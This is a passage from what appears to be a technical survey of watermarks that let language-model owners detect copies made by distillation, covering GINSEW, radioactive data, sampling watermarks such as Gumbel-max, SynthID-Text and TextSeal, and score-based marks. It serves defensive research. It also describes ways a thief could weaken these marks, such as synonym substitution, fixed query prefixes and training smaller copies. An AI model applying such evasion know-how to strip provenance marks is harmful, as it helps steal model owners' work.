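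$$\tau\,(0.5 + \varepsilon)\,P(0.5 - \varepsilon \le p \le 0.5 + \varepsilon)$$

where $\tau$ is the marked share of answers and $p$ is the classifier's probability for the target class. The wave can change the top class only when $p$ is within $\varepsilon$ of one half. If 5 per cent of film reviews are that uncertain, the loss is at most $0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.05$, or 1.75 percentage points.

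### Results on four text tasks

The source models were versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, each fine-tuned for one task. The thief queried them with half of the training text and trained a copy for 20 passes, either on the full probabilities or on labels drawn at random from them. For each task, the researchers ranked 10 copies of the marked model and 20 other models by the strength of the wave. In every task, all 10 copies ranked above the 20 others, for a mean average precision of 1.00.

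For comparison, they adapted DeepJudge, a test by Chen and colleagues that needs no watermark. It measures how closely a suspect's probabilities match the source model's. In the table, performance means accuracy for the first two tasks. For the other two it means F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels.

| Task | Source: no mark / marked, top class / marked, drawn label | Copy: probabilities / drawn labels | DeepJudge precision: probabilities / drawn labels |
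|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.8 / 92.5 / 88.4 | 92.0 / 91.3 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Sentence pairs | 87.0 / 86.8 / 85.8 | 86.2 / 86.1 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Parts of speech | 90.7 / 90.7 / 90.3 | 89.8 / 89.7 | 0.54 / 0.48 |
| Named entities | 91.3 / 91.3 / 91.0 | 87.7 / 87.4 | 0.84 / 0.40 |

A random ranking would average about 0.40, so DeepJudge scored close to chance in three of its eight results. The comparison was unfair, though, because ten of the 20 "other" models were copies of the same source model without the wave. A similarity test should rank those copies highly, but here doing so lowered its score. It is fairer to conclude that checking for the wave can distinguish a copy of the marked version from a copy of the unmarked one, which a similarity test alone may not do.

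On film reviews, the copy trained on drawn labels was 91.3 per cent accurate, although only 88.4 per cent of those labels were correct. Training had averaged out the random errors in the draws.

The small losses from drawn labels in the two word-labelling tasks are hard to reconcile with the published formula. Suppose the part-of-speech model is certain that a word is an ordinary verb, and the target class is proper nouns. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the formula reduces the probability of the right label from 1 to about $1/1.4$, or 0.71, so a drawn label is wrong more than a quarter of the time. If half of the words are marked, the score should fall by more than ten points, but the reported fall is 0.4 points. The experiments presumably altered far fewer answers than the formula implies.

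The wave also survived when the copy started from RoBERTa, a different pretrained model, and when the owner tested a copy on text that the thief had not used. In the named-entity task, detection was imperfect when $\varepsilon$ was below 0.12. Zhao and colleagues recommend returning labels drawn from the class probabilities, because a thief who receives the full probabilities can keep only the top class and erase the wave.

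### Two secret halves of the vocabulary

Because a text generator has no single class to carry the wave, GINSEW (generative invisible sequence watermarking) randomly splits the vocabulary into two halves and treats each half as a class. Zhao and colleagues keep the halves secret, along with the frequency and the random lists used in the hash.

When a query $x$ arrives, the service computes $g(x)$ from the second token of the query, as before. At each step of the answer it adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the first half to get $Q_1$, and those in the second half to get $Q_2$. It then computes

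$$\tilde Q_1 = \frac{Q_1 + \varepsilon\,(1 + \cos(f_w\, g(x)))}{1 + 2\varepsilon}, \qquad \tilde Q_2 = \frac{Q_2 + \varepsilon\,(1 - \cos(f_w\, g(x)))}{1 + 2\varepsilon}$$

and multiplies every token's probability by $\tilde Q_1/Q_1$ or $\tilde Q_2/Q_2$, depending on its half. The new totals still add up to 1, and tokens within a half keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose the first half has a total probability of 0.6 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. At the top of the wave, the new total is $(0.6 + 0.4)/1.4 \approx 0.71$. At the bottom it is $0.6/1.4 \approx 0.43$. A token in the first half that started at 0.30 ends up at 0.36 at the top and 0.21 at the bottom. The hash depends only on the query, so the wave stays at the same height for the whole answer. Depending on the query, the answer leans towards or away from the first half throughout.

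This avoids the worst problem with applying CosWM's formula to a whole vocabulary, which is that it would regularly insert random words, but the problem remains at steps where only one word fits. Say the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, and all the plausible alternatives are in the same half. At the unfavourable end of the wave, that half's total probability falls to about 0.71, and the other half's rises from almost nothing to 0.29. Averaged over the wave, sampling from these probabilities would pick a word to which the model gave almost no probability at about one in seven such steps.

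Zhao and colleagues mostly avoided this by using beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the one with the highest overall probability. A word with a probability of 0.71 is normally still chosen. Their examples of marked translations contain mild changes, such as "isn't" for "is not".

### How the wave reaches a copy through text

The thief does not see these probabilities. If the service samples its words, the wave affects how often words from each half appear, and a copy trained on many answers learns those frequencies.

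Beam search makes the signal's effect on the text less direct, because a change in probability matters only if it changes the chosen words. But in ordinary prose, the top candidates often have similar probabilities. Suppose each half of the vocabulary has a total probability of 0.5, with "the" at 0.25 in the first half and "these" at 0.30 in the second. At the top of the wave, "the" rises to 0.32 and "these" falls to 0.21, so "the" is more likely. At the bottom, "these" is more likely, at 0.39 to 0.18. Over thousands of queries, the half that the chosen words tend to come from still depends on the second token of the query.

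The results fit this account. When the service sampled from the five most probable tokens instead of using beam search, the signal rose from 18.3 to 23.3 for translation and from 11.4 to 13.8 for stories. Sampling also gave much worse text. The BLEU score for translation fell from 34.2 with beam search to 31.5, though some of that difference would exist without a watermark.

A thief who knows the method might avoid the wave by starting every query with the same two words. The hash would then never change, so every answer would favor the same half of the vocabulary by the same amount. The copy might learn that constant preference, but there would be no wave for it to learn. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. An owner could respond by hashing more of the query, but the copy would then be trained on fewer examples of each hash value.

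### Testing with probabilities and with text

The main test assumes that a third-party arbitrator, such as a law-enforcement agency, can run both models and read their internal probabilities. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) accordingly classes GINSEW as a white-box defence. The test requires far more access than the theft, which needed only the interface.

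The arbitrator also needs queries to put to the suspect, which can be the thief's own, if the owner stored them, or other text. For each query, the arbitrator computes the secret hash value $g(x)$ and records the total probability of the first half at each step of the suspect's answer. The arbitrator then discards steps where that total is 0.6 or lower and measures the strength of the wave with the same periodogram as for CosWM. Zhao and colleagues treat a score above 5 as evidence of copying.

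With text alone, the arbitrator records a 1 for every token from the first half and a 0 for every token from the second. The rest of the procedure stays the same, except that there are no probabilities to filter. Zhao and colleagues reported a text-only score of 8.35 for a copied translation model that sampled its words. This shows that the wave can be detected from text alone, but they tried this test on only one of their three datasets and chose the threshold of 5 using probabilities, so the false positive rate of the text-only test is unknown.

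More text doesn't always make the test more reliable. All the tokens in an answer share a hash value, and so do all the answers to queries with the same second token. A thousand translations of German sentences that begin "Ich habe" therefore test only one position on the wave. They will also contain "have" unusually often, whether or not the model is a copy, and if "have" is in the first half, the signal at that position will look high. Independently trained translation models would share many of these coincidences, so testing more models that aren't copies with the same key would not show how often a different key gives a false alarm.

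Karim and colleagues used a better safeguard in their 2026 comparison with CosWM. They computed the suspect's score for the owner's key and for 1,999 fresh random keys, and counted a detection only if at most one of the random keys scored as high as the owner's. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at one in a thousand, provided the owner's key was also drawn at random. GINSEW could use the same check, since an arbitrator can easily draw new halves and new random lists.

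### Translation and story endings

Zhao and colleagues tested GINSEW on two collections of German-to-English translations, IWSLT14 and WMT14, and on ROCStories, where the model reads four sentences of a story and writes the fifth. They compared it with the two synonym schemes by He and colleagues, the fixed rule of 2021 and the context-dependent CATER. For each watermark and dataset, they trained 20 copies of the marked model and 30 models on the original human-written data, then ranked all 50.

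Each cell of the table gives text quality, then mean average precision out of 100. Quality is BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with human text, for stories. Without a watermark, the quality scores were 34.6, 30.8 and 16.5.

| Watermark | IWSLT14 | WMT14 | ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed synonyms | 33.9 / 100 | 30.5 / 100 | 15.8 / 100 |
| CATER | 33.8 / 76.4 | 30.5 / 78.3 | 15.6 / 83.2 |
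| GINSEW | 34.2 / 100 | 30.6 / 100 | 16.1 / 100 |
| Fixed synonyms, after attack | 32.7 / 63.1 | 29.6 / 62.3 | 14.8 / 59.6 |
| CATER, after attack | 32.7 / 68.5 | 29.5 / 63.1 | 14.9 / 64.2 |
| GINSEW, after attack | 33.1 / 87.7 | 29.8 / 86.9 | 15.1 / 93.2 |

GINSEW lowered quality by 0.2 to 0.4 points, slightly less than either synonym scheme, and its test ranked every copy above every other model.

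The attack replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms from a list of 50 well-matched pairs. A random ranking of these 50 models would score about 44 on average. Under the attack, the fixed synonym rule lost at least two thirds of its advantage over this chance score, while CATER, which started with a smaller advantage, lost between a quarter and a half. GINSEW beat the better of the two by 19 points on IWSLT14, 24 on WMT14 and 29 on ROCStories. GINSEW should have an advantage, because its signal involves the whole vocabulary and most words are not on the attack's list.

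The size of the gain is less certain. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack as a change to the copy's text after the copy has generated it. That could not affect a test that uses the copy's probabilities, yet GINSEW's scores fell too. Either the attack also altered the text used to train the copies, or GINSEW's scores here were computed from text. If the arbitrator had probabilities for GINSEW but only the altered text for the synonym schemes, part of the gain comes from better access to the suspect model.

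A thief could weaken the watermark more by training a smaller copy than by using the synonym attack, for about the same loss of quality. Copies with four or six layers in each half of the network were always detectable, but with two layers the mean average precision fell to 64.4 on IWSLT14 and 53.7 on ROCStories. The two-layer translation model still scored 33.2, one point below the six-layer copy. A convolutional network, which has a different design, was in between at 84.2 and 92.1. Zhao and colleagues suspect that small models lack the capacity to learn the wave. If so, the watermark is weakest in the compact models that people often use distillation to make.

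The owner also has little room to adjust the watermark's strength, $\varepsilon$. Below 0.1, the researchers had trouble finding a clear peak, and above 0.2 the text got worse. The signal was still detectable when half of the copy's training data came from other sources, but it weakened as the share of watermarked data fell further.

### GINSEW on larger language models

These generators were all small networks that did one job. A translation model always gets the same kind of query, so its copy is trained on that kind and the owner tests the copy on it too. A general assistant answers questions, writes code and summarises documents, and many of its queries start with the same few words, such as "Can you" or "Write a". If the service adds its own fixed instructions before the user's text, the second token of the full input is always the same, so the owner would have to skip those instructions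 before computing the hash.

There seems to be only one published test of GINSEW on larger language models. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. The source model had 7 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The copies started from three pretrained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used GINSEW's default settings, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a frequency of 16.

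The source model's accuracy fell from 88.76 to 69.03 per cent. With 20 test queries, GINSEW's test flagged the copies in 4 to 8 per cent of trials, and flagged models that were not copies in 7 to 16 per cent, so it could not distinguish the two groups. With five queries, it flagged almost no models.

The loss of accuracy is the more serious result. Mathematical reasoning has many steps where only one token is right, and at those steps GINSEW's formula gives substantial probability to wrong tokens. This may not fully explain the loss, because a sampling watermark that adds a fixed bonus to the scores of a secret group of tokens should disturb those steps less, yet it reduced accuracy almost as much, to 71.15 per cent.

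The failure to detect copies is weaker evidence, because twenty queries supply at most 20 positions on the wave, and Zhao and colleagues had warned that GINSEW needs a relatively large set of test queries. Researchers also have little reason to tune a competing method that they use as a baseline. However, the copies had certainly trained long enough to learn some hidden patterns. Ma and colleagues hid an arbitrary equation in a tenth of the source model's answers, and within 20 queries the copies completed it in at least 99 per cent of trials. The test for the fixed synonym rule had the opposite problem from GINSEW's and flagged nearly every model, copied or not. A proper test of GINSEW would use thousands of queries and a weaker wave, and would report the accuracy lost at each strength.

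Later researchers have used periodic signals for other purposes. *Signal Watermark on Large Language Models* (2024) uses a wave to influence which of the top-ranked tokens the model picks, but the method is meant to recognise generated text and was not tested on copied models. *RaMark* (2026) hides a sinusoidal pattern in generated tables of data and uses the same periodogram as CosWM to look for it. This mark is meant to pass to models trained on the data, but an owner can slightly shift the numbers in a table, as CosWM shifts probabilities, and cannot do the same to the words in a sentence.

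## Sampling watermarks that a copied model inherits

Zhao and colleagues designed GINSEW to catch copied models, whereas Google and Anthropic use text watermarks to recognise machine-written text. These sampling watermarks leave a pattern in the text, and a program with the secret key can check any passage for it. A model trained on watermarked passages picks up part of the pattern. Researchers call this radioactivity, a term from work on images. The original model's owner can therefore use the same watermark to look for copies, without planting triggers or wrong answers.

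### Pictures that leave a trace in training

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) wanted to detect whether someone had trained a classifier on a particular collection of images. They changed the images almost invisibly but kept the correct labels, because a developer could find wrong labels by looking at the classifier's mistakes.

A classifier compares the features of a picture $x$, written $\phi(x)$, with a list of weights for each class. The owner of a picture collection picks a secret random direction $u$ for each class and shifts the features of that class's pictures slightly towards it. Training builds up the weights for a class from the features of its pictures, so the weights of a classifier trained on the marked pictures also lean towards $u$.

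To shift the features, a program has to alter pixels. For each picture it looks for a version $\tilde x$ that minimises

$$-(\phi(\tilde x) - \phi(x))^{\top} u + \lambda_1 \lVert \tilde x - x \rVert + \lambda_2 \lVert \phi(\tilde x) - \phi(x) \rVert$$

with a limit on how far any pixel may change. The first term rewards movement towards $u$, and the other two keep the picture and its features close to the originals.

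The test measures the cosine similarity between $u$ and the suspect model's weights for the class. If the suspect was not trained on the marked pictures, the similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features. With 512 features that is 0.044, so a similarity of 0.2 or more would occur by chance two or three times in a million. The owner combines the p-values from all the classes. A classifier trained from scratch arranges its features differently from the network the owner used for marking, so the owner fits a linear map between the two sets of features before the test.

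A classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet gave a p-value of $10^{-4}$ when only 1 per cent of its training pictures carried the mark, and its accuracy changed by at most about 0.1 points. An owner who can't see the weights can compare the suspect model's loss on marked and unmarked pictures. A lower loss on the marked ones suggests that the model trained on them.

This method doesn't protect a classifier from extraction, because the thief supplies the images and the owner's model supplies only the labels. A thief who copies a text generator trains on text that the owner's model wrote, so the owner can mark the training data.

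### A favoured list for each context

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple way to watermark generated text. Before the model picks each token, a program hashes the preceding token and uses the result to choose a random share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary to favour. It then adds a bonus $\delta$ to the score of every favoured token, which multiplies the token's weight by $e^\delta$ (at a temperature of 1) before the weights are rescaled into probabilities that add up to 1. The length of the watermark's context window, $n$, is the number of preceding tokens that determine which tokens are favoured, so here $n = 1$.

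Suppose the model has written "They walked along the" and gives "river" a probability of 0.40, "road" 0.35 and "beach" 0.25. The list for "the" includes "road" but not "river" or "beach". With $\delta = 2$, the weight of "road" is multiplied by about 7.4, and after rescaling, the probabilities are 0.80 for "road", 0.12 for "river" and 0.08 for "beach". The list depends only on "the", so "road" also gets the bonus after "beside the" and "across the". After "a", the list is different and may include "river" instead.

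The test needs the hash and its key but not the model. For each token in a passage, it recomputes the list from the preceding token and checks whether the token is on it. If $X$ of $N$ tokens are favoured, the statistic is

$$z = \frac{X - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N \gamma (1 - \gamma)}}$$

In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with $\gamma = 0.25$, 28 of the 36 tokens in a marked passage were favoured. Unmarked text of the same length would contain about 9 favoured tokens, and the chance of it containing at least 28 is about $10^{-13}$.

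An earlier version of the rule banned every token not on the list, which could prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The bonus does much less damage when only one token fits. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.99 and only its alternatives get a bonus of 2, its probability falls to 0.93. GINSEW's formula, at its default strength, could lower it to 0.71.

### Keyed random numbers

The bonus still makes some words more likely than the model intended. Gumbel-max sampling, which Aaronson and Kirchner introduced for language models, avoids this on average. As Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal*, the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The program then picks the token with the largest value of

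$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for the token. Suppose the key gives "river" 0.3, "road" 0.9 and "beach" 0.6. With the probabilities from before, the three values are about 0.05, 0.74 and 0.13, so the program picks "road".

Picking the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$ is the same as picking the smallest $-\ln(R_v)/p_v$. Over random keys, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate $p_v$. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. The rates here add up to 1, so token $v$ is picked with probability exactly $p_v$.

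To test a passage, the owner looks up the number $R$ for each token in it and adds up $-\ln(1 - R)$. In the example, "road" contributes 2.3. Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average, and marked text scores more because tokens with high numbers tend to be chosen.

A copy can learn the watermark even if the probabilities stay the same on average, because the average is over many keys and an owner normally keeps one. Under that key, "road" has the number 0.9 every time "the" precedes it (if $n = 1$), so it is chosen after "the" more often than the model's own probabilities would suggest. The thief's training text contains many such consistent preferences.

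With Gumbel-max, the same prompt always produces the same answer. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, avoids this by drawing several candidate tokens from the model and running a knockout tournament among them, in which a keyed function scores the candidates in each round. Like Gumbel-max, it leaves the average token probabilities unchanged. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes Claude's text watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, and *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) says that Anthropic uses it in Claude models released since August 2026. The copying that Anthropic alleged for February and for May to July therefore involved older models, so a test for this watermark could not confirm it.

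### Why short windows are easier to learn

If a copy initially gives "road" a probability of 0.35 after "along the", and then trains on text where "road" follows that phrase 80 per cent of the time, its probability will move towards 0.80. The copy learns separate word preferences, such as "road" after "the", rather than the key or the hash. It needs examples for each context because the favoured list for one context can't be predicted from the list for another.

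Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, measured how much of a watermark a copied model learns. They were mainly interested in publishing models that watermark their own text without a special sampling program. They generated 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then trained a second Llama 2 on the passages once. In a variant, they trained the copy on the source model's watermarked probabilities, which a thief usually doesn't receive.

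The table gives the median p-value for a 200-token passage written with ordinary sampling. A window of 0 means every context has the same favoured list. The favoured lists covered a quarter of the vocabulary.

| Watermark | Window $n$ | Source model | Copy trained on text | Copy trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured tokens, $\delta = 2$ | 0 | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ |
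| Favoured tokens, $\delta = 2$ | 1 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Favoured tokens, $\delta = 2$ | 2 | $9 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Favoured tokens, $\delta = 1$ | 1 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 | $1 \times 10^{-75}$ | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Gumbel-max | 3 | $5 \times 10^{-73}$ | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 | $4 \times 10^{-72}$ | 0.3 | 0.4 |

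The source model's text is about equally easy to recognise at every window length, but the copy's text becomes harder to recognise as the window grows. With $\delta = 2$, the copy reproduced a fixed list almost perfectly and learned most of the lists set by a single preceding token, but the watermark based on pairs of tokens was barely detectable in its text. The 164 million tokens of training text contained about 5,000 examples of each single-token context on average, but most pairs never occurred.

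A copy can learn the longer windows, but with more difficulty. When Gu and colleagues trained a copy for five times as long on the probabilities, with more data, the median p-value for pairs fell from 0.1 to 0.012. The result for Gumbel-max with a window of 2 may be inflated, because about a third of the three-token sequences in that copy's text were repeats.

These conditions favoured the owner, since the copy started from the same network as the source model and trained only on marked text. Gu and colleagues also ran an experiment that was closer to theft. They trained Alpaca, a model that answers most harmful requests, on marked answers from Llama 2-Chat, which refuses them. The copy still answered 71 per cent of harmful questions, and its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 for Llama 2-Chat's mark. They conclude that a watermark in a passage is not enough to blame the watermarked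 model for it. The mark is still useful to an owner looking for copies, because it correctly showed where Alpaca's training text came from.

An owner may also be able to detect a mark too weak to show in one passage by combining many. A single passage with a p-value of 0.1 has a $z$ of about 1.3. If the passages don't keep repeating the same contexts, ten equally marked ones together would have a $z$ of about 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000.

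### Four tests for a suspect model

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tests for whether a model was trained on watermarked text. Running the ordinary watermark detector on the suspect model's output works poorly, because most contexts in that output never appeared in the watermarked training data and so add noise but no signal. The tests therefore focus on contexts that probably did appear there.

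With open-weight access, the owner feeds marked text through the suspect model. At every position, the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and the owner checks whether that prediction is on the favoured list for the context. Suppose the marked text reads "They walked along the road". Given "They walked along the", the model might predict "road", which is on the list, or "river", which is not. Its predictions are never added to the text, so it stays in contexts where the source model's mark was active.

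With black-box access, the owner can't control the context so closely. The owner sends the suspect prompts like those the thief probably used, collects its answers, and counts only tokens whose preceding tokens also occur in marked text from the source model. In one test, this filter lowered the p-value from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$ for the same amount of text.

Both tests are stronger if the owner has stored the answers the thief received. Otherwise, the owner generates new watermarked text on similar subjects and relies on common phrases to supply the shared contexts.

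The experiments imitated a developer who builds a chatbot from someone else's answers. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 1 on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers generated by Llama 2-Chat, about 14 million tokens. Both models had 7 billion parameters. The mark used favoured lists covering a quarter of the vocabulary, a bonus of 3 and a window of 2. Across runs, marked text made up 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the training data, and the rest was unmarked answers from the same source model.

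The open-weight test scored 225,000 tokens and the black-box test 600,000. The table shows how much marked data each test needed to reach the stated p-value.

| Access to the suspect | Owner has the thief's answers | Owner does not have them |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 1% marked: $p < 10^{-30}$ | 5% marked: $p < 10^{-5}$ |
| Black-box | 1% marked: $p < 10^{-10}$ | 10% marked: $p < 10^{-5}$ |

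Even in the hardest case, in the bottom right, marking a tenth of the training data was enough. That test used about 1.5 million generated tokens before filtering, which Sander and colleagues put at about 10,000 queries. A company that sells its model to the public could hardly notice so few queries.

The top left case is the weakest evidence that watermarking is useful, even though it has the most impressive p-value. In that case, the owner has the exact training answers and the suspect's weights, and can check whether the suspect finds those answers unusually predictable. Sander and colleagues report that this check also reaches $p < 10^{-30}$ without a watermark. The watermark matters in the other three cases, where they found no reliable alternative.

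Owners will often have stored answers from many accounts without knowing which ones the thief used. Sander and colleagues tested this case with open-weight access and 5 per cent marked data, varying the share of the stored answers that had gone into the copy. When the share was one in a thousand, the average p-value was about $10^{-6}$, not much better than with no stored answers. It was $10^{-16}$ at one in twenty and below $10^{-30}$ at one in ten. An owner who can narrow the suspicion to a group of accounts therefore gets much stronger evidence.

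Training on watermarked text does little harm to a copied model's performance. On four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, copies averaged 15.7 per cent when trained only on marked answers and 15.8 per cent when trained only on unmarked ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the copy trained only on marked answers scored 31.0 per cent, compared with 33.6 per cent for the one trained only on unmarked answers, though copies trained on 5 or 50 per cent marked data scored slightly higher than both.

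### Why each context counts only once

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already pointed out that repeated phrases are not independent evidence of a watermark. If the list of favoured tokens after "Barack" includes "Obama", every "Barack Obama" in a text adds one to the count, even if a person wrote the text.

The error grows with the amount of text. Suppose a model that never saw the watermark writes 10,000 tokens, 400 of which repeat one favoured pair. A quarter of the other 9,600 are favoured by chance, so the total is 2,800 instead of the expected 2,500. This gives a $z$ of 6.9 and a p-value of about two in a trillion. If the repeated pair is counted only once, the total is 2,401 of 9,601 and $z$ is almost exactly 0.

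A radioactivity test that counts each combination of context and token only once can still give false positives, because the owner's prompts may contain marked text. Language models often reuse phrases from a prompt, and the reused phrases carry the mark into the answer. When Sander and colleagues tested models that had not trained on marked text, the p-values should have averaged 0.5. With no precaution beyond counting each combination once, they averaged 0.053 for the open-weight test and below $10^{-30}$ for the black-box test, which would almost certainly have led to a false accusation.

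They therefore also ignore any context that already appeared in the prompt or, in the open-weight test, earlier in the text given to the suspect model. With both rules, the averages were 0.46 and 0.42, close to what they should be. They also proved that the count then follows the expected binomial distribution for a model that never trained on marked text. The synonym watermarks of He and colleagues failed the same check, giving p-values that were too low for models that had not trained on marked text.

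Even an accurate p-value is evidence only that the suspect trained on marked text, not that its developer queried the source model.

### Window length and training

Sander and colleagues also compared window lengths, using continuations of English Wikipedia articles, all watermarked, as the training text. The table gives the average p-value as a power of ten, so $-10$ means $10^{-10}$. The black-box test scored 30,000 tokens.

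| Watermark | $n = 1$ | $n = 2$ | $n = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured tokens, source's text (100 tokens) | −8.6 | −6.4 | −6.7 |
| Favoured tokens, copy | −43.7 | −10.2 | −1.4 |
| Gumbel-max, source's text (100 tokens) | −7.7 | −7.6 | −7.1 |
| Gumbel-max, copy | −47.2 | −18.4 | −2.8 |

The pattern matches that of Gu and colleagues, with more text to test. With a window of four tokens, a black-box test finds almost no trace of the watermark in the copy, though the watermark remains clear in the source model's text. Gumbel-max was at least as easy to detect in the copy as the favoured lists, so a watermark can leave average token probabilities unchanged and still pass to a copy.

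An owner who wants to catch copies should therefore prefer a short window. However, a short window makes the mark easier to notice, and it makes Gumbel-max text repetitive.

Copies learn this kind of mark quickly. In a test with 10,000 scored tokens, open-weight access and fully marked training data, the average p-value was about $10^{-21}$ after one pass and $10^{-35}$ after four. Unlike DAWN's isolated false labels, a sampling watermark repeats the same preferences in thousands of answers, so the copy trains on many examples of them in a single pass.

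The owner needs to test the copy on the subject matter it was trained on. A copy trained on English articles gave a black-box p-value below $10^{-50}$ when it continued English text, but p-values between about $10^{-8}$ and 0.01 for four other languages. An owner who doesn't know what the thief asked about can test several subjects and combine the p-values, as Sablayrolles and colleagues did with image classes. Combining the p-values for all five languages still gave a result below $10^{-50}$.

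### Reasoning traces

By 2026 the most valuable thing to copy from a language model was often its reasoning trace, the steps it writes out before an answer. Mathematical reasoning allows less choice of words than conversation does, so it is a harder test for a watermark.

*TextSeal*, which a team at Meta published in May 2026, adds a second key to Gumbel-max. At each step the program uses the first key with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The detector scores each token under both keys and gives more weight to tokens where several continuations were plausible. In 6,000 comparisons of marked and unmarked answers, people had no overall preference in 79 per cent of cases and chose the marked answer in 50.9 per cent of the rest.

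For the distillation test, Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write reasoning traces for 5,000 mathematics problems with TextSeal, Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text and no watermark. They used a window of 3 for every watermark. They kept only correct traces for problems that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could not already solve, which left 1,991 to 2,408 traces per method, and then trained a copy of the Qwen model on each set. Accuracy on school-level mathematics problems rose from 64.5 per cent to between 75 and 80 per cent, with or without a watermark.

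The copied models inherited all three watermarks. The p-value for TextSeal was about $10^{-110}$, or $10^{-84}$ without the extra weight for tokens where the model had more choice. When each copy trained on the same amount of data, Gumbel-max left the strongest watermark. TextSeal's second key evidently weakens its signal somewhat.

These results are for the easiest case, in which the owner had the suspect's weights and the exact traces it trained on, and every trace was marked. They show that a watermark with a window of 3 can transfer through about 2,000 documents, even in mathematical text, but an owner facing a competitor's chatbot would have far less information. Chang and colleagues ran the black-box test from 2024 on 1,200 copies trained on traces from the same DeepSeek model. The test detected 29 per cent of the copies with a window of 1 and 1.3 per cent with a window of 3.

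### A mark carried by scores

A copy does not inherit a sampling watermark if the thief uses the source model only as a judge, to score the copy's own answers for reinforcement learning. The copy then trains on its own text, which doesn't contain the watermark. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a judge in this way.

Li and colleagues put the mark in the scores instead. The owner lists several features of an answer that can take either of two acceptable forms, and secretly prefers one form of each. Some are superficial, such as single or double quotation marks in code, or ending an argument with "Therefore" or "So". Others are ways of solving a problem, such as using coordinates in a geometry proof or doing without them. Each question tests one feature. If $r_0$ is the honest score from 0 to $R$, the service returns

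$$r = \mathrm{clip}\big(r_0 + \rho R\, c\, \phi\big)$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the form the answer takes, $c$ is the owner's preferred sign, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and $R$. With $R = 100$ and $\rho = 0.05$, an answer worth 80 points gets 85 if it takes the preferred form and 75 if it takes the other. Answers worth less than 60 keep their honest score, as do answers where neither form is recognisable.

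A difference of ten points is enough because training compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers the copy generated to the same question. If all the answers in the group are equally good, their scores differ only because of the secret preference.

When Li and colleagues marked one feature at a time, copies used the preferred form 6 to 65 percentage points more often than copies trained on unaltered scores. When they marked four features at once, the increase was 7.6 to 15.4 points across nine combinations of copy and judge, including copies judged by GPT-6 Astra. The effect also appeared on problem sets the copies had not trained on. Accuracy hardly changed.

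To test a suspected copy, the owner asks it new questions, adds 1 for each correct answer in the preferred form, subtracts 1 for each correct answer in the other form, and divides by the number of questions. The owner compares the result with the results of reference models trained without the marked scores. In the two settings that Li and colleagues tested this way, all eight marked copies scored higher than all 100 reference models, and 40 unrelated models from other families stayed below the detection threshold.

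This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from a sampling watermark. A suspect that beats all 100 reference models has a p-value of 1/101, about 0.01, and getting a lower one would require training more reference models. The reference models must also resemble the suspect closely enough for a fair comparison, but the suspect's developer might not reveal how it was trained.

Four two-way preferences also allow only 16 codes. A code that differs from the owner's in one preference still gets half the score on average, which in these experiments was above the threshold for the true code. A match could therefore identify the wrong judge if several companies marked their scores with the same features. As with trigger sets, the owner would have to register the code before any dispute. More features would help, but each one requires enough questions to teach it to the copy and enough to test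 for it later.

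## Detecting an inherited watermark through an interface, and what weakens it

An owner who suspects a competitor of copying usually sees only the text the competitor's service returns, not its model's weights. The owner also doesn't have the exact answers the suspected copy was trained on, and may not know what the competitor asked about. Sander and colleagues' black-box test works under these conditions, but it relies on contexts that recur in the source model's watermarked text, so it detects very few copies when the watermark's context window is 3 tokens long.

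In October 2026 Chang and colleagues, a Meta team that includes two designers of the older test, proposed WM-Basin as an alternative to counting favoured tokens. The owner works out how training on the suspect's text would change another model, then checks whether training on text marked with the secret key would change that model in a similar way.

### A direction in the weights

The idea came from copies whose weights the researchers could inspect. They fine-tuned the same base model twice on the source model's answers to the same prompts, once with the watermark and once without it. If $\Delta_{\text{total}}$ is the change in the weights after training on marked answers, and $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ the change after training on unmarked ones, the part due to the watermark is

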